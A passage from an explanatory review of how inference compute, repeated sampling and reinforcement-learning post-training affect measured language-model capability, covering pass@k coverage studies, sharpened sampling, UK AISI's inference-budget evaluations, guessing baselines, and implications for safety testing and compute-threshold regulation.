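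Accuracy also depends on how the paths are scored. For each of 100 questions, Wang and Zhou ranked the same ten paths from PaLM 2 Large in three ways. Choosing by total probability gave 37 per cent accuracy, which was worse than greedy decoding at 44. Length normalisation raised it to 51, and confidence in the answer raised it to 72. All three scores come from the model's own probabilities, so this is good evidence of a latent capability that both greedy decoding and beam search had failed to reveal. The gain was smaller for complex artificial tasks, where the models seldom produced useful reasoning without worked examples to imitate.

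### Base models given many attempts

A base model has only been pretrained, and post-training is any training that follows. To improve reasoning, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model is updated to make the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common version, scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem.

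Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The largest k was usually 128, but it rose to 1,024 for small, hard tests such as AIME 2024. The same pattern appeared in all three areas. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

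To study the training itself, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at different points in GRPO training.

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
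| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At 150 steps, the two models are practically level at k = 256. Three of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried ended slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, so the claim that base models overtake trained ones is too strong here. It is clearer that single-attempt accuracy more than doubled while coverage stayed about the same. By 450 steps, coverage had fallen by five points, or about 43 problems, which suggests that long training on the same problems made some solutions harder to reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the change in pass@256 alongside pass@1.

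The models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In one set of programming problems that Yue and colleagues list individually, the trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of those.

Coverage can increase when a model gains new abilities. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, had higher coverage than its base model at every sample count tested. The lack of a similar gain from reinforcement learning is therefore some evidence that it did not add new abilities.

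In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. A single sample was right 23.5 per cent of the time and pass@16 was already 91 per cent, so most of the problems needed few attempts.

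In another small model, much of the early gain from training came from better formatting. Du and colleagues identified internal features that training had strengthened, many of them related to formatting, and strengthened them directly in the untrained model. Under a grader that required the right format, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as after training. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored format. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy on that second measure from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so the longer run also improved the answers themselves.

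### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, then sharpening them directly should bring similar gains without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They sample answers in proportion to

P(answer)^α

with α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. The five-answer example from the beginning shows the difference, where the model's most probable answer was B1 although A was the more likely first token. The table shows how often each method would return the three main answers when both use a power of 4.

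| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 36% | 16% | 59% |
| A1 | 30% | 59% | 29% |
| A2 | 24% | 24% | 12% |

At the first step, low temperature widens the gap between A's 0.6 and B's 0.4, regardless of how those probabilities are divided among whole answers. Three answers share A's probability, while nearly all of B's belongs to one. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers accounts for this difference.

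Computing the sharpened distribution exactly would mean scoring every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it. Whether the program keeps the new version depends on the two versions' sharpened probabilities, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

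The table gives accuracy in per cent. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

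In mathematics, sharpened sampling recovered more than four fifths of the gain from GRPO, but lowering the temperature alone recovered more than half. Sharpened sampling's large lead over GRPO in the last row means little, because GRPO had made that model worse at programming.

The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, while in the main comparison the other methods generate only one answer each. A vote among nine samples might have narrowed the gap. Still, the method uses no verifier or outside scorer, so the whole improvement came from the base models' weights.

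Two differences may explain why this method worked when beams ranked by the model's own probability failed. Sampling with α = 4 favours probable answers without always selecting the most probable one, and Karan and Du found that this value worked better than higher ones. Their solutions were also short, averaging 679 tokens on MATH500, while those in the AIME beam experiments ran to many thousands. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends the method by using the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling.

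### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

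The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised those answers. The gap was smaller on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

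An 8-billion-parameter model checked the solutions, and its mistakes matter more as k grows. If a base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 30 of 1,024 samples, and the checker wrongly accepts 5 per cent of such solutions, it will accept at least one of them 79 per cent of the time. That error would favour the base model, so it can't explain the gap. Rejecting valid but untidy solutions could explain it, since base models often write untidily. Wen and colleagues checked each solution several times and inspected some by hand to reduce both errors.

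Yue and colleagues had also checked solutions by hand, for problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks don't show the base model relying more on luck than the trained model, but they cover few problems and a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested.

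Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more likely, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. The effect can be slow, however. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make the written reasoning checkable.

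### Solutions that the base model did not find

The other reply, made by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in ProRL (2025), is that most training runs are too short to produce anything new. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL claims that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also acknowledges some loss of coverage.

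Abdulsalam and colleagues tested a model whose training data they knew completely. They trained a small network on rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time. It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one by one on the harder problems. With 1,024 samples per problem, the network solved 62.5 per cent of the easiest group and none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems from those two groups within 16 samples.

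It did so by merging steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the trained network could turn "bae" directly into "a". The training data contained no merged steps, and a program confirmed which of the network's merged steps were valid.

The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits too long to work through step by step, even with 1,024 samples. Afterwards, with 16 samples each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels. It also used a shortcut that no demonstration had included and no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

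This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can create a usable new method. But the problems were hard because of the token limit. The model already knew the individual rules and might have solved many of the problems with more room to write, so the training may have shortened its solutions more than it expanded the set of problems it could solve.

Making individual steps more reliable can also look like a new ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and training raises the success rate of each from 10 to 90 per cent. The chance of a complete solution rises from one in ten billion to 35 per cent. Before this training, the model could already produce each step, but no realistic number of samples would have contained the whole solution.

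When every sampled answer to a problem fails, GRPO has no successful answer to favour, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by adding 20 solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds, chosen for problems at the edge of the model's ability. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8.

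Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable after training. Judging by the totals, 38 other cases that had been solvable no longer were. Because training involved a teacher, the result is partly distillation and isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone found the new solutions. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7 per cent on MATH500 with one attempt, against 34.5 per cent in Yue and colleagues' test, so some of the gain may come from better formatting or finishing within the length limit.

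*Select and Improve* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on one of two ways to solve a problem got better at using it during reinforcement learning but didn't discover the other. Models fine-tuned on both learned to choose between them. Across these comparisons, reinforcement learning seems able to produce new methods but doesn't always do so. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

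### Telling an existing ability from a lucky guess

The number of samples needed is the simplest thing to report. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that, as k grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, which is practically all of them if the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The paper instead proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of attempts. Most of Du and colleagues' 29 problems would count at a τ of a few per cent, but a problem solved once in 1,024 attempts would not.

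Failures need a similar threshold. Abdulsalam and colleagues' hardest problems had 1,024 failures each. The rule that put the success rate below 3/128 after 128 straight failures puts the rate for these problems below about 0.3 per cent, a low limit but not zero. By the exact formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 2,995 failures in a row. Failures also can't rule out knowledge inside the network, since a probe has picked out factual answers that never appeared in a thousand samples.

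A chance baseline matters most when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve about 2 per cent of problems with 16 guesses, 23 per cent with 256 and 64 per cent with 1,024. On a 30-problem test, 64 per cent is about 19 problems, not far below the 23 that Yue and colleagues' base model solved. Real samples cover fewer numbers than random guesses because they cluster on a few values, but coverage at k = 1,024 on this test is still poor evidence of ability unless other evidence rules out luck.

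For multiple-choice questions, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly. If its accuracy is a and the chance rate is c, the share it knows is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, one that scores 40 per cent on four-option questions knows only 20 per cent of the answers, and half of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

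For open-ended answers, the baseline for chance success has to come from the model's own guesses. Yue and colleagues asked their base model to answer AIME problems without any working and removed the problems it occasionally got right. On the remaining 18, the base and trained models' curves followed much the same pattern as before. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by chance.

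When a model could have guessed the right answer, someone has to read its reasoning. A complete and valid derivation is much harder to produce by accident than a three-digit number, so even one in a thousand samples shows that the model can assemble the solution, though not that it can solve the problem on request. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses pass@k with many samples for hard problems because base models often make formatting errors and vary greatly between attempts. This is a reasonable way to look for potential before post-training, but only the success rate on each problem distinguishes a solution that training could soon make routine from one that turned up once.

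## Evaluations that report performance across inference budgets

Tests of the leading AI models rarely use beam search. Testers who want to spend more compute let the model work for longer or give it more attempts. Their results are relevant to the general claim that extra inference compute reveals more of what a model can do, but they don't directly measure the effect of beam width.

A beam ranked by the model's own probabilities draws only on the weights, while a model working in a computer terminal can gather new information by running a program, reading the error message and trying something else. Its weights stay fixed, but its success depends on the model, its tools and the time it had.

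In these tests, a larger inference budget raises scores by ten points or more on some benchmarks and by almost nothing on others. The rules about repeated answers can affect scores as much as the budget does.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The broadest study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

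Each run could use between 5 and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the run could continue past the amount of text the model can read at once. On the five main benchmarks, the model could also submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half of those runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the program had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

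The token totals include both input and output. An agent processes its history again as input at every step, so a total of 10 million tokens includes far fewer than 10 million tokens of output.

The table gives the average gain, in points, from raising the budget beyond the top of its usual range. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the average gain across the two conditions divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

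| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget tested | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 12 |
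| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues count TerminalBench among the benchmarks with little left to gain, but it was tested at only 1.4 times the usual budget, and its scores rose almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

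AISI's blog post on this work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Both this figure and the one in the table can be right, although they look inconsistent, because most of that range lies within the usual budgets.

### Where the curves level off

AISI calls performance plotted against the inference budget a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower limit on what the model can do. To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

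slope = [score(limit) − score(limit / 2)] / log₁₀(2)

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as level. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's suite of short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones mostly kept improving. No model levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam within the usual budget, but without feedback five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

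The threshold for counting as still rising is very low. A slope of 1 means a gain of 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling, so two late successes in 500 runs (100 tasks, five runs each) are enough. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, one late success is enough. The hacking result is more convincing because it holds for all ten models.

Flat curves can also reflect runs that stopped early. To save compute, the program ended a run when a separate model judged that three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. In runs without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench run and at least 92 per cent of those on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam before they used up their budgets. The flat HealthBench curve therefore mostly shows that the models ran out of new answers, not what they would have done with 10 million tokens of useful work. McFadyen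 and colleagues warn that a different set-up might find larger gains.

AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. HealthBench fits this explanation, since the models had no tools and couldn't see the doctor-written criteria that graders used to mark their answers.

These curves measure a form of coverage, so they can't fall as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission, even if the model gets no feedback on which one was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

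### What changes when a model learns it was wrong

The effect of feedback is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam. The published gains imply that the six models answered about 24 per cent of questions correctly on their first submission. When they could keep submitting, at least one submission was correct for about 33 per cent of questions without feedback and about 50 per cent with it.

Both the 33 per cent and the 50 per cent depend on a grader who knows the correct answer. For the 33 per cent, the grader checks the submissions after the run, while for the 50 per cent, the grader marks each answer during it. If an answer is wrong, the model can rule it out and keep looking, and the run ends when an answer is right. The last answer is therefore correct whenever any answer was, so top-1 accuracy equals coverage, but only because the grader selected the answer.

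This test is fair only if a real user would have such a grader. A programmer with a good set of tests has one, and so does a hacker, who can see whether the break-in worked. For an open expert question, a person would already need to know a good deal about the answer to tell the model that it is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues make the same distinction. In their data, feedback clearly raised the rate of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

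They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench, but by only three to six points on the other three benchmarks. Newer models gained less from the split. Three of them did slightly worse with it on FrontierMath, presumably because each short run stopped too early.

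The same six models can score 24, 33, 50 or 61 per cent on the same expert questions, depending on the evaluation rules. All four figures are valid, but comparing two models means little unless both followed the same rules.

### How far guessing gets

McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent that can keep submitting could guess its way to the answer. If a question has m equally plausible answers, the chance that n independent guesses include the right one is

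1 − (1 − 1/m)^n

Five independent random guesses at a four-option question have a 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76 per cent, chance of including the right option. Guesses that never repeat do better, and four of them always include it. A beam returns distinct candidates, and an agent that is told its answer is wrong has every reason to try a different one.

| Plausible answers | One guess | Five independent guesses | Five distinct guesses | At least two of five guesses right |
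|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 76% | 100% | 37% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% | 50% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% | 0.1% |

The last column tests a rule that McFadyen and colleagues use to exclude luck. They count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of the model's five runs solve it. This works well when lucky guesses are rare. With 100 plausible answers, requiring two correct runs instead of one cuts the chance of a false positive from about 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. On four-option questions, the rule would still credit a model that guessed at random with more than a third of the questions, and with more if each run could submit several answers.

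Models' guesses also beat these figures, because a model can often rule out some answers without knowing the right one. Removing multiple-choice questions doesn't fully solve this. If a question asks for a whole number and only ten values are plausible, a model that is told when an answer is wrong will find the right one within ten submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models needed 13 submissions with feedback to make 90 per cent of their gains, so elimination may account for some of the improvement. Asking the models to guess without any working, as Yue and colleagues did for competition mathematics, would give a rough idea of how much.

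In AISI's hacking exercises, the agent has to find and submit a hidden string of text. The agent is unlikely to guess the string, so late successes are good evidence of ability.

### Long tasks and time horizons

About 8 per cent of those hacking tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, according to AISI, and some took up to 50 million. A test capped at a few million tokens would have recorded all of these as failures.

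The main reason seems to be that long tasks need long runs. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used with the time the task takes a skilled person, and found that the two rose together. A one-minute task took roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

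A 2026 forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two effects that can make performance rise with the inference budget. One is that more effort makes success more likely on a given task. The other is that bigger tasks take more work, for people as well as for models. If an evaluation stops an agent partway through a 20-hour job, the failure is little evidence about whether the agent could have finished, and a later success with enough time isn't evidence of a hidden ability.

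The inference budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, a popular measure of progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. AISI estimates that the best models have a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, at an 80 per cent success rate on its narrow hacking tasks. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in estimated horizon was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, which makes the doubling time about three eighths shorter.

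The sevenfold difference may be an overestimate. In a comment on the forum post, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that another group produced similar curves by cutting agents off early, so those curves probably understate the best performance available at each cost. AISI also estimated its horizons by cutting runs off at different token counts. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might plan differently and finish longer tasks than AISI estimated.

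Newer models usually made better use of a large budget, so a test with a fixed limit may miss more of their ability each year. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Measuring the floor

All of these budget studies measure the most a model can do. Someone who relies on a model also needs to know how often it fails at something it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four close variants.

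Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered between 96 and 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4 per cent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family with several tries and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

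Some drop is inevitable. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will get 16 answers in a row right, say four tries at each of four variants, only 61 per cent of the time. The leading models do much better, which suggests that their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped there far less than it did with text. A larger inference budget may therefore improve a model's best-case performance much more than its worst-case performance, which may hardly change.

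The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The results still support reporting both figures. A user who saw only the score with several tries, which was 100 per cent for all of the top five, would not know about these failures.

### Safety tests with small budgets

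For some dangers, the best performance a model can reach matters most. A hacker can fail many times, lose little, and know when an attempt has worked. These are close to the conditions under which coverage is the right measure, so a small test budget can mislead people who make safety decisions.

AI companies' safety policies often call for stronger precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The first figure might fall below a threshold that the second exceeds. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60, although the total adds up over many tasks and repeats.

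The averages in this example don't show how much repeated runs would help. An attacker could split the 50 million tokens for one run into 25 runs of 2 million. Those would solve 72 per cent of tasks if each run had a one-in-twenty chance of solving any given task, but still only 5 per cent if a few tasks were always solved and the rest never were. Readers can't tell which case applies unless testers publish success rates for individual tasks.

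In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Brown proposes reporting curves of performance against compute, and wants companies' preparedness policies to account for realistic high-compute use. In slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown puts the cost of a typical safety test below $100, notes that a state could easily spend $10 million, and proposes that tests project performance at budgets nobody has tried.

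Testing at larger budgets seems well justified, but projecting results so far ahead is difficult. AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points to the success rate, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic budget axis. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, each further point on such a line takes exponentially more tokens, and the line can't stay straight for ever. In AISI's example, the success rate rises by 25 points as the budget grows 25-fold. Continuing at that pace would take it past 100 per cent at about 400 billion tokens, or roughly $80,000 at the same price per token. The line therefore has to bend somewhere before $10 million, and the cheap runs don't show where. According to the Stanford slides, the only way to know how a long-running agent will behave after a month is to run it for a month.

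AISI offers a more modest way to choose a budget, which Irregular proposed. It uses cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small budgets, because almost no attempts succeed, and rises again at very large ones, because runs that won't succeed keep adding to the total. An attacker who cares about money would stop at the budget where cost per success is lowest, but one who needs a particular success might spend well beyond that.

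*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026), another paper from the same conference, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and run dangerous-capability tests at that level. This would fix the most obvious mismatch, where a company tests a model at one setting and sells it at a higher one. But the declaration would cover only a single call to the model, and the paper notes that one task for an agent can involve hundreds of calls, so a limit on each call doesn't limit the total. Developers can't control the budget for models whose weights anyone can download, and for these the paper recommends only disclosure in the model's documentation.

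### Training-compute rules

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶, and California's AI safety law also has a compute threshold. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that such rules become less useful if users can raise a model's performance after training.

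Caparelli Piochi gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. It took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well under the European threshold, yet matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. This shows that training compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do, but not that R1 made up for less training with more inference, since both models reason at length before answering.

The exchange rate between inference and training compute is more informative. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference is equivalent to three to ten times more training, with gains often levelling off after a few tenfold increases. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reached a similar result from benchmark data. Ruiloba Portilla did the work through a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which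 has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but the conclusions are the fellow's own.

The best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations used 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, while those trained with 10²⁵ used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla converts this into a 25-fold increase in inference compute for a tenfold reduction in training compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, but either number fits the estimate that Ord cites. Raising a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to the level of one trained with 10²⁷ would take three such steps, or between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens, if the rate held throughout. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that it would, because scores levelled off in every period studied, and concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should leave room for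 gains from inference.

The evidence for levelling off has two weaknesses. Each curve joins the average scores of the ten best models at each token count, so it compares different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. Some of the benchmarks are also exams capped at 100 per cent, so their curves must flatten eventually. In AISI's tests, agents were still improving at tens of millions of tokens, and in Ruiloba Portilla's own data the largest useful budget grew over time on most benchmarks.

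The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a success rate that rises by the same amount with every doubling of the inference budget shows diminishing returns and also means that a small-budget test misses some of what a model can do. On these estimates, if users come to spend 14 times as many tokens per problem, a regulator would have to lower a training-compute threshold about tenfold to cover the same abilities. Testing models at large budgets would be a more direct check, because the trade-off between training and inference compute varies so much between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark.

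### What to report

Most published scores lack the detail needed to place them on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks they used, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69 per cent gave no token budget, 56 per cent didn't give the number of independent runs per task, and 46 per cent didn't give the number of submissions allowed.

A usable report would state the budget in tokens or money as well as in samples or beams. It would say what ranked or graded the answers, and whether the model received any feedback on its success during the run. It would give top-1 accuracy alongside coverage, ideally with the share of tasks the model solves every time. It also needs an estimate of what guessing would achieve with the same number of attempts, and the slope of the performance curve at the largest budget. If the curve is still rising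 there, the report can't give a plateau. For that case, METR (2026), a group that measures how well AI handles long tasks, describes two alternatives, which are to report the score at a fixed cost or the cost of reaching a fixed score.

The table applies this to two results, Lample and Charton's second-order differential equations and the expert questions in AISI's study.

| What to report | Second-order equations | Humanity's Last Exam |
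|---|---|---|
| Budget | Beam widths of 1, 10 and 50 | Up to 5 million tokens per run |
| Scorer | The network's length-normalised probability, then a mathematical check | A language model comparing each answer with the reference |
| Feedback during the run | None | None in half the runs, right or wrong in the others |
| Top-1 accuracy | 43.0% at width 1, unknown at width 50 | About 24% on the first submission |
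| Coverage | 81.2% at width 50 | About 33% without feedback, 50% with it |
| Chance baseline | Near zero for whole solutions, unknown for a wrong sign or coefficient | Unknown, but without multiple-choice questions |
| Still rising at the largest budget? | Yes, by about 12 points per tenfold increase in width | Without feedback, for one model of six |

Anyone who reruns the equation test can report the missing top-1 accuracy with almost no extra computation, because the search already ranks all fifty candidates.
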